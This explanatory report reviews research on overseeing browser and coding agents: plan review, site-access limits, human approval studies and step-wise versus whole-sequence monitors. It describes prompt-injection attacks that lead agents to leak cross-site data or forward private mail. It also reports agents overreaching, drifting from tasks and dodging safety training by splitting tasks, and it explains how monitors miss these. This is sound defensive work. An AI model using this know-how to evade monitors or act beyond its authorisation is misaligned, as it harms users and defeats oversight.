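The running total kept the train traveller within budget but left them with tickets for two-thirds of a journey. A check before the first purchase would have been better. In plan review, the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and a person or program checks the list before the task starts. If the prices are known by then, the reviewer can add them up and see the $120 total before the agent buys anything.

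For the refund, the agent might propose to search the webmail for the shop's name, read the order confirmation, open the shop's website, and submit a refund form with the order number. The user approves the sequence once instead of answering questions along the way.

The approved plan can then serve as a rule during the task. One of the rules Barke and Murali list is that every irreversible action must follow from an authorised plan. Forwarding a bank statement isn't in the refund plan, so a monitor would block it even if the user were away. They present this rule as a natural extension of existing ones and did not find it in the related work they surveyed.

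Plan review is particularly useful against prompt injection because the agent can write the plan before it opens any email or web page, so hidden instructions cannot influence it. But if the agent can revise the plan after reading the mailbox, an attacker can influence the new version, and the user has to review it again.

A program can also look for gaps before the task begins. Barke and Murali suggest checking whether each value in a plan has a source and whether the agent could take an important action before it has the necessary evidence. Their example is an agent told to issue refunds but given no tool to check whether the customer has returned the item. For our user, a similar check could show that the mailbox search may return several orders and that no step in the plan determines which one the user means. The agent could then ask about the jacket before it opens the mailbox.

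A plan's weakness is that the agent writes it before knowing what the pages contain. For example, the agent can't list the company that handles a shop's returns before it has seen the shop's refund page. A strict monitor would stop the task when the agent departed from the plan. If the agent had to request approval for every such change, the user would be back to approving one step at a time.

A vaguer plan avoids these interruptions but authorises a wider range of actions. Barke and Murali warn that instructions such as "resolve the issue" leave open what evidence is sufficient and which actions need approval. "Handle the refund" would have the same problem. Plan review also does little for users who approve the plan without reading it. Even careful readers can check only what the plan contains, and "submit the refund form" doesn't specify which jacket to refund.

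## The case for limiting what the agent can reach

Every monitor described so far misses some dangerous actions. Auto mode's classifier, for example, missed 17% of a coding agent's real overreach. People who favour limiting an agent's reach expect some failures to get through, so they try to limit the damage in advance. If a malicious email misleads an agent that can open the user's mailbox, bank and work documents, all three are at risk. An agent that can open only one shop's website can't leak much beyond an address and some old orders.

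Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have only the access its current job requires. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that it will be a necessary part of any defence against prompt injection, alongside methods that separate instructions from data. Its main attraction is that ordinary software can enforce it, so even an agent that follows an injected instruction can't use a login that isn't in its browser.

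### The same-origin policy

Browsers already limit websites in this way. Under the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, code from one website can't read or change another website's pages. If a user has a bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the malicious site can't read the account balance. The policy also applies when one site embeds part of another, as happens with many advertisements. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port, so the http and https versions of the same site count as two origins.

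The policy restricts code but not people. A user may copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another, because browsers are designed on the assumption that a person who does this means to. A browser agent can do the same thing automatically. It reads text on one site, keeps it in its history and types it into another site, and the browser handles this as if a user were typing.

An agent can leak information from one site to another without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* describes a test in which the agent in BrowserOS, an open-source browser, had to summarise a page with a second site embedded in it and write the summary into a text box on the page. In every run, the agent copied information from the second site into the first. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained an injected instruction,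 so the result is specific to embedded content.

### Seven products compared

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products by hand at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built test pages on two domains, with harmless facts about which animals a fictional Alice liked. They put some of the facts in embedded pages or other tabs, so they could tell from an agent's answers what it had read. They also asked each agent to type into a page and checked whether it would follow instructions written on the page.

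| Product | Reads embedded content from other sites | Reads other sites' open tabs | Types into pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
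| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four products could both read another site's content and type it somewhere else. Firefox's agent was the most restricted. It received only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Edge's agent read every open tab but couldn't fill in a form to send the contents anywhere.

The tests recorded what each agent did, which isn't always the same as what it could do. Some agents refused because the product gave them no way to act, and others refused because of the model's training. A better attack might overcome the training, but it couldn't make an agent use a function the product doesn't have.

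The researchers then showed that a page they controlled could get Atlas to give it content from a different site. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the conditions for the same attack, but the simple injected instructions the researchers tried did not work there, and they did not set out to write better ones. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, but much better evidence for its main conclusion that the barrier between websites in these four products was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

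Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid these browsers for now. They call for designs that isolate the agent's work on each site, track where information came from, and reserve some sensitive actions for people. Microsoft, whose browser was among the more restricted, supported the research with gifts. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to AI agents.

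Some of Atlas's agent features have since moved to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). Rijo reports that the extension can act in open tabs in Work mode but can only read them in Chat mode, so a user who just wants a summary can choose Chat mode.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

A strict same-origin policy for agents would make many tasks impossible. Parker gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Chrome's design, called Agent Origin Sets, instead keeps two lists of sites for each task:

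- **Read-only sites:** the agent may read these but can't click or type on them.
- **Read-writable sites:** the agent may read, click and type.

In the shopping example, the recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable. A hostile comment under the recipe might still cause the agent to order groceries the user didn't want. But it couldn't get the agent to post the user's home address under the recipe, because the agent can't type there. If a page embeds content from a site on neither list, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't show that content to the model.

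The planner, which reads web pages, can propose a new site but can't add it. A separate gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task, without access to untrusted page content that could skew the decision. Chrome also checks a new site when a page starts the navigation itself. The fixed rule that limits model-written addresses to known, public ones also applies.

The first version Google shipped tracked only the read-writable list. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Gemini about two months later, it could still read embedded content from other sites. However, they asked it for summaries, which may not use the same controls as an agent task. In August, Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits agents to sites relevant to the task, but did not mention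 the two lists. Google has published no figures on how often the gating function admits a bad site or blocks a useful one.

In the refund task, the agent has to type in the search box to search the mailbox, so the webmail site must be read-writable. Chrome could then stop a malicious email from sending the agent to an attacker's website, but the agent could still forward the bank statement, because forwarding happens entirely within webmail. It would be safer for the user to open the order confirmation and share that page with the agent. Chrome allows the planner to use shared pages, and the agent would then need to act only on the shop's site.

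### Keeping accounts and passwords away from the agent

Users and employers can also limit an agent's reach before a task starts.

| Measure | What it takes away | What the agent can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | The user's existing logins | Public pages and whatever the user types into the request |
| Separate browser profile | Accounts in the user's main profile | Any account the user signs in to in the new profile |
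| Site allowlist | Every site not on the list | Everything the user can do on the listed sites |
| Password manager | The password itself | The account, once signed in |

OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in Atlas, in which the agent used no existing cookies and signed in to an account only with the user's specific approval. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, this mode reduces the agent's access to sensitive data and makes it less likely to act as the user on a website.

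A separate browser profile has a similar effect, because each profile keeps its own cookies and saved logins. Anthropic recommends one without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. It also lets a company's administrators set an allowlist, and advises companies with sensitive data to keep the list short. Claude in Chrome is off by default in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for regulated health data. Once someone turns it on, it can't open any site until an owner allows particular sites or changes the default policy. Allowing only approved sites is safer than keeping a list of forbidden ones, which always leaves some out. Anthropic acknowledges that its own list of blocked sites is probably incomplete.

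With a password manager, the agent can use an account without learning the password, so an attacker can't obtain the password and use it later. 1Password fills in the login directly, and Anthropic states that neither passwords nor one-time codes enter Claude's context. The product also has to keep the model from reading the filled field, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome and Atlas's agent could read text in a password field even though the screen showed only dots.

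### Smaller tasks with checks on both sides

An agent's freedom also depends on how much of the task it gets to plan. Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026), in *Agents on a LEASH*, describe a system that divides a job into small tasks written in advance. Each has three parts, as in this example from a login page:

1. **Check before:** find the username box, which confirms that the agent is on the right page.
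2. **Act:** type the username.
3. **Check after:** read the box and confirm that it contains the right username.

If either check fails, the agent stops and waits for the next run. A model does the checks as well as the action, so the checks can also be wrong, but each involves a much narrower question than whether a whole task went well.

The researchers used LEASH to screen papers submitted to the *Journal of AI Research*. The agent signed in with a privileged account, checked details such as formatting and author names, and wrote its verdict in a spreadsheet. Of its first 91 verdicts on the live site, 82 were correct. Some of the errors occurred because the agent judged the quality of authors' answers when its instructions were only to check that the answers existed. A person made the final decision, so a mistaken verdict couldn't reject a paper by itself.

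For comparison, the researchers gave Comet one general instruction and ran it three times on a private copy of the site with five sample papers. It assessed all five papers correctly in one run and three of them in another. In the third run, it couldn't open a file and never finished. It also tried seven addresses it had made up during that run. These attempts did no damage, but opening a working address with a privileged account might have. LEASH made no errors in three runs on the same copy.

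Three runs are too few to show how much safer LEASH is, and Michelson and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the safety gain. LEASH also gives the agent instructions but no explicit prohibitions. The agent's account could still reject papers, so the small tasks only make a mistaken rejection less likely, whereas a login without permission to reject papers would make it impossible.

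### Harm inside an allowed site

Limits on which websites an agent can reach can't stop it from returning the wrong jacket on the right shop's site. They also can't stop an attack that stays on one site, such as a product review that causes the agent to post the user's private details in a public reply.

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness on 28 linked test websites. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted text. Among the defences they tested was SOPGuard, proposed in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, which asks the user before the agent writes one site's data into another. With SOPGuard, between 53% and 73% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. A real attacker would have less control, so these figures measure how many attacks SOPGuard leaves possible, not how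 often real attacks would succeed.

Several research systems set finer limits:

- **SPIDES** hides untrusted and private parts of a page from the model until it needs them, and asks the user before that information influences a risky action or goes somewhere it shouldn't. It blocked every attack in the same test, but websites have to label the parts of their pages.
- **ceLLMate**, which Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *ceLLMate*, describe, checks the request that a click sends to the website instead of the click itself. It can enforce a rule such as "no orders above $50". Websites have to provide a map of what each request does.
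- **Prismata** disables buttons that the task doesn't need, so an agent ordering a bow tie can't reset the user's password. It works without any help from the website. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, report that it cut attack success from 85.5% to 0.7%, but it doesn't stop a fake review from influencing which bow tie the agent buys.

The website can also enforce the limit. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested a check that accepts a request for account access only if it matches what the user's task authorised before the agent started. Injected text misled the agent in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every request and no harm followed, which is close to what limits are meant to achieve. The service also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. But the check works only if the service receives a list of what the task authorises.

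### What the limits cost

Some legitimate tasks need the access that a limit removes. In Zverev and colleagues' test, 22 of the 56 harmless tasks required moving information between sites, as our refund task does. The researchers chose the tasks partly to include such cases, so the share in everyday use may be quite different.

A system can ask the user instead of blocking an action, but that brings back the interruptions that limits are supposed to reduce. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed that the user would always distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, which real users may not do.

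The effect on performance seems smaller. SOPGuard made tasks 2–6% slower with no measurable loss of success, and ceLLMate added 7–15% to response times. Prismata reduced success on harmless tasks from 29.9% to 26.6%, though an agent that fails about 70% of these tasks without any limits isn't a good guide to current products.

Set-up work is probably the bigger obstacle. Phone apps and ordinary programs have developers who specify what access they need. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, a browser agent has only a user, who makes a request in plain language and may know nothing about security. Meng and colleagues had models choose the rules from the user's request, and the best models were right more than 94% of the time, which still leaves some tasks with the wrong limits. Writing LEASH's small tasks is worth the effort for a journal that screens papers every week, but not for someone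 requesting a single refund.

### Fewer actions to judge

Limits also make the remaining checks easier. The monitor described earlier detects 90% of dangerous actions and flags 5% of harmless ones. With 20 dangerous actions among 1,000, only about 27% of its flags were correct. If 880 of the harmless actions take place on public pages, in a browser with no logins or private data, the agent can take them without a check. The monitor then checks only the other 120 actions. It flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 5 of the 100 harmless ones, so about 78% of its flags are correct. It still misses two dangerous actions, but a reviewer has 23 flags to read instead of 67.

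OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already works in a similar way, with a sandbox that leaves only a small share of actions for a person or an automated checker to judge.

Limiting what the agent can reach can also simplify what has to be checked. Deciding whether an action serves the user's goal takes judgment, but software can tell whether a shopping agent has left the shop's website by comparing two addresses. SOPGuard checks whether text from one site is about to go into another, which is harder because the agent may have reworded the text. It relies on a model to trace the source, and the better models were highly accurate even with ten sites.

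The saving depends on the unchecked actions being harmless. Opening a public web page is safe for an agent that has seen nothing private, but not for one that has just read the user's mailbox.

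## Do people catch the dangerous actions they are asked to approve?

Even tightly restricted agents leave some decisions to the user, and designers tend to assume that the user gets them right. Zverev and colleagues assumed this when they tested SPIDES, and OpenAI may have done so in its estimate for Operator. Anthropic, which sells an automated alternative to these approvals, ran the largest test of that assumption, but it studied people supervising a coding agent, not a browser agent.

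### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study in which they approved or refused a coding agent's commands in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

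The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With a sample this large, chance could shift the testers' rate by only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also reports how far the two sets of catches overlapped, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
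|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, six more than the 937 the classifier stopped alone. That raises the share caught by about half a percentage point. People refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, presumably because the commands a classifier misses often look ordinary to people too.

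Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people have to approve many mostly harmless actions, could explain this drop. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session, and the late group may contain more testers who click quickly, because they get through more prompts. Fatigue also can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

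Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode in this study. The classifier's 0.4% comes from a different set of actions.

### What developers do with approval prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were fine, so neither figure proves that people are careless.

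People's efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear (some reports had both problems). For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a set-up script authorises whatever the script contains. These reports all describe damage, so they don't show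 how often review prevents it.

Developers also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving each action to intervening when something looks wrong.

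This may be a sensible way to use limited attention, but it could also mean that more actions go wrong before anyone reacts, because an interruption can come after the damage. The study doesn't measure how many dangerous actions the interruptions stopped. Not everyone makes this shift. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step.

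### Do people read plans more carefully?

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is some of the best evidence for reviewing a task instead of its steps. People don't approve everything by reflex, and a plan gives them more to judge than a single command does.

But users may reject a safe plan because they want a different method or have noticed that the request left something out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers revising plans with their agents and suggesting solutions before work begins. Some of this useful steering would count as rejection. Anthropic didn't plant dangerous plans to test its users, so nobody knows what share they would have caught.

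Rejection rates also vary between products. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding tool called HULA, whose users approved 82% of its plans. HULA's users may have been less careful than Claude Code's, or HULA may have written better plans, but the approval rate alone doesn't show which. *Waypoint* also cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of an action.

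The most relevant web study had similar findings. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action became visible, people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping it. Planning may therefore help mainly by preventing problematic actions, and it doesn't replace a check during the task.

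### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ranged from 0, for a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible, company-wide harm. A score of 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

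Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level, but these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions.

Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen because auto mode sessions tend to run longer and give the pipeline more to flag. Longer sessions also have more time to go badly wrong, so the bias could run in the other direction.

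The users weren't randomly assigned to a mode either. If people follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions will include more work where mistakes can be severe. The comparison is compatible with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is much stronger evidence.

### Would people do better with a browser agent?

There are good reasons to expect a catch rate above 13.6% in a browser. The testers had none of their own code at stake, whereas a user who mistakenly approves a $600 purchase loses the money. Browser actions can also be easier to understand. Most people know what "Send this email to Anna?" means, while even a programmer can find a shell command hard to interpret. Finally, a browser agent that asks only before consequential actions may ask one or two questions per task instead of dozens.

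Studies with everyday tasks report higher detection rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Each approval prompt plainly described the action, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

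People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, and 35% let the agent read private messages, but 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. Many people would welcome that call even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding the call, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

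A second group had help from a model that approved eight harmless actions itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. This is close to what advocates of automated checks propose, since participants should have rejected most of the actions they were asked about. Yet they blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. A day of 18 actions is probably too short for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts might help more over a longer period. But the result suggests that sending people the right actions to review is not enough to ensure that they block them.

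Yan's third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions until later, and they then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. Yan couldn't determine why. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

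### What the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a prompt that shows only the last step hides the problem.

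Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, with 20 people per version of the prompt. Half the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
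| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have reduced unsafe approvals more than the full log did, but the difference was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and the same number with the log.

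The summaries in this test were always correct. In practice, a monitor has to work out an action's consequence before it can warn the reviewer. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89% of violations in a separate test, so a person relying on it would have had no warning about the other 11%.

These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, as were seven of 18 actions in Yan's, and people who keep seeing bad requests learn to look for them. Participants here refused 8–14% of harmless requests, while Claude Code users refuse only 3% of all requests. The tasks differ, but a working user is unlikely to stay as suspicious as Hossain's volunteers when almost every request is fine. Anthropic's study was more realistic in this respect because it planted only one dangerous command per session.

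### Watching an agent and reviewing its work

A user can also watch the agent instead of waiting for it to ask for approval. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this on 16 websites with manipulative designs, such as a ticked box that shares personal data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it if they disagreed.

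Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time on their own and 85% when supervising Operator. For pre-selected settings, the rate rose from 33% to 80%, but it fell from 40% to 25% when a site wrongly implied that the user had to register. Each result comes from only about 11 people, so the figures for individual designs are unreliable. Part of the improvement also came from Operator itself, which avoided many of the tricks and paused to ask about others. The researchers found that supervisors focused on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of manipulation elsewhere on the page.

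People can also miss errors when they review a finished task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 technology workers, of Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft, where several of the researchers work. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

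Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The team therefore designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. When they wrongly accepted an answer, however, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. The questions were factual, so mistakes had no consequences, but the same false confidence could lose a user money when approving a payment.

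People notice errors much more easily when something visibly fails. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced a hidden defect and sometimes a defect that made an automatic test fail. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and felt confident even when they missed them. In a browser, a declined card is a visible failure, but a refund for the wrong jacket produces the same confirmation page as a refund for the right one.

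Even with warnings, people often fail to notice that an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised. One travel agent inflated a competitor's price to promote a preferred company. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Participants noticed a problem in 8.6% of cases after a general disclaimer at the start, 20% with a reminder beside each response, and 25% when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output. Technical experts did slightly worse than other users in all three conditions. The study didn't measure whether people approved the agents' actions, but people who notice nothing wrong have little reason to refuse.

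Asking for approval at better times might help. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) collected 400 web tasks from real users, whose styles ranged from hands-off supervision to taking over completely. The researchers trained models to predict when a user would step in, and users rated agents with these models 36.8% more useful. Such predictions could remove many pointless interruptions, but a model that learns when people usually intervene may also learn not to flag the errors they usually miss.

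*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that asking for approval too often can make the whole system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the user with harmless requests before the dangerous one. The argument comes from a model of reviewer fatigue, and nobody has shown how many browser confirmations it takes to tire a reviewer.

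### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies measures how often people catch a rare, dangerous action by a browser agent when they have something to lose. An experiment could measure this by giving each participant a mailbox, a shopping account and a budget, and letting them keep whatever money is left at the end. Participants would use the agent for several weeks, because habits may take that long to form.

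Researchers would randomly assign people to approve each consequential action, approve a plan at the start, rely on an automated check, or combine the check with their own approval. At a random point, the agent would propose one harmful action, and the software would quietly block it if the participant approved. Some of these actions should involve a wrong amount or recipient, some an injected instruction, and some a detail only the participant knows, such as which jacket didn't fit. People should have a real advantage over the classifier on the last kind, which testers could not show with Anthropic's dangerous commands.

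The main results would be the detection rate, the share of harmless actions refused, and the time each method takes. If each participant is shown one harmful action, reliably distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 60% one would take nearly 400 people per group. Recruiting that many would be expensive, but the four groups together would need only about 50% more people than Anthropic recruited for its coding study.

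## Does a view of the whole sequence detect more than step-by-step checks?

People often approve dangerous actions, so it matters what an automated monitor catches first. When harm builds up over several steps, a monitor that sees all the steps usually detects more than a monitor that sees only the latest step. But the gain depends on what the monitor looks for, and it can disappear in long tasks. Most of the evidence comes from agents that call software tools, write code, or operate a desktop or phone. None of the studies below compares the two approaches on a browser agent working on live websites.

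### Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking parts

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025) tested whether language models notice a harmful task that a user has split into innocent-looking subtasks. It covered 50 agent tasks in eight categories, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. Splitting a task helped the user get past the agent's own safety training. GPT-4o, for example, refused about 50% of the plain requests but only 10% of the split ones.

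The researchers then asked models to judge from the subtasks whether the user meant harm. Accuracy reached 86% at best, and the models did much worse with the subtasks than with the plain request. Adding unrelated harmless subtasks lowered accuracy drastically. More capable models weren't necessarily better monitors, and neither simple prompt changes nor combining several models reliably helped. A monitor can therefore see every subtask and still fail to infer the user's intent.

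Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much seeing the whole sequence improves detection. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless ones. A language model played the agent and simulated the results of its tool calls, so the agent never used a real website or account. The table shows results for four monitors built on the same model, each limited to false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations.

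| What the monitor saw and judged | Detection rate | First alarm at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The conversation so far, judging the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| The conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a model had picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The wider view cut the miss rate from 22% to between 4% and 7%. This is the best evidence for monitoring the whole sequence, because the monitoring model and the limit on false alarms stayed the same. The narrow monitor still did fairly well, probably because many harmful sequences contain an action that looks bad on its own, often several requests before the last one.

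The wider view can also cause false alarms. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses as soon as it would have to do something harmful. Most monitoring models still flagged 28–48% of these, even when asked to judge only the agent's actions, partly because of how bad the conversation sounded.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, and only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

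### When the agent drifts from its task

An agent can also drift from a harmless request without anyone intending harm. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a monitor for such drift and tests it on 248 task sequences involving desktop software, financial reports and hospital records. In 80 sequences, the agent kept to the task. In 81, it departed from the task at a known step, for example by changing the goal or taking on a wider role. In the other 87, it either only appeared to make progress or carried on after finishing.

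After each step, a language model assesses whether the agent has stayed within its role, is still pursuing the user's goal and has evidence for what it does. Fixed formulas turn the answers into a deviation score *u* for that step, and the monitor keeps a running total *s*:

*s*ₜ = 0.85 × *s*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

The monitor raises an alarm if one step scores above 0.75 or the running total passes 0.65, among other triggers. In one desktop task, the agent had to turn the volume up to maximum. It finished at step 4 but carried on with plausible-looking confirmation steps. Steps 5 and 6 scored 0.47 and 0.38, both too low to raise an alarm on their own. The total after step 6 was 0.85 × 0.47 + 0.38, or 0.78, so the monitor raised an alarm.

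He et al. compared their monitor with existing ones. The table shows F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines precision *P* and detection rate *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Monitor | What it saw | F1 for drift | Harmless sequences without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Latest step | 28.6 | 99.1% |
| R-Judge | Last three steps | 32.3 | 99.6% |
| AgentAuditor | Complete record, after the task | 29.5 | 99.6% |
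| He and colleagues' monitor | Each step, plus a memory of the task | 86.2 | 99.1% |

Seeing the complete record hardly improved detection compared with seeing one step. He et al. conclude that a monitor needs to know what the user authorised and compare each step with it. That seems right, but the test favours their monitor, because R-Judge and AgentAuditor look for safety problems and the researchers ran both with their usual instructions. A judge that reads the whole record and is asked whether the agent is still doing the user's task might score much higher.

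An earlier experiment in the same paper has a similar problem, because it changed both how much of the sequence the model was given and what it had to look for. The experiment used sequences in which an attacker works only through legitimate tools. The researchers tried nine measures of single steps with three models, and the best combination had an AUC of 73%. (AUC is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful example as worse than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.) When a model instead rated whole sequences on role, goal and evidence, the AUC was 97–99%.

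The monitor was much worse at detecting needless work, with an average F1 of 34. The version using GPT-4o caught 30 of 31 cases on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that a task is complete, but only one of 26 on financial reports, because needless checking looks like careful analysis. Browser tasks probably include both kinds. A shop displays a confirmation page after an order, but nothing on the screen shows when a search for a good hotel is complete.

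The weakness of step-by-step checks is clearer in *OSGuard*. Its best checker labelled 79.9% of single actions correctly, but when it guarded an agent through 45 desktop tasks, the number that ended unsafely fell only from 17 to 15. The checker turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have ended safely.

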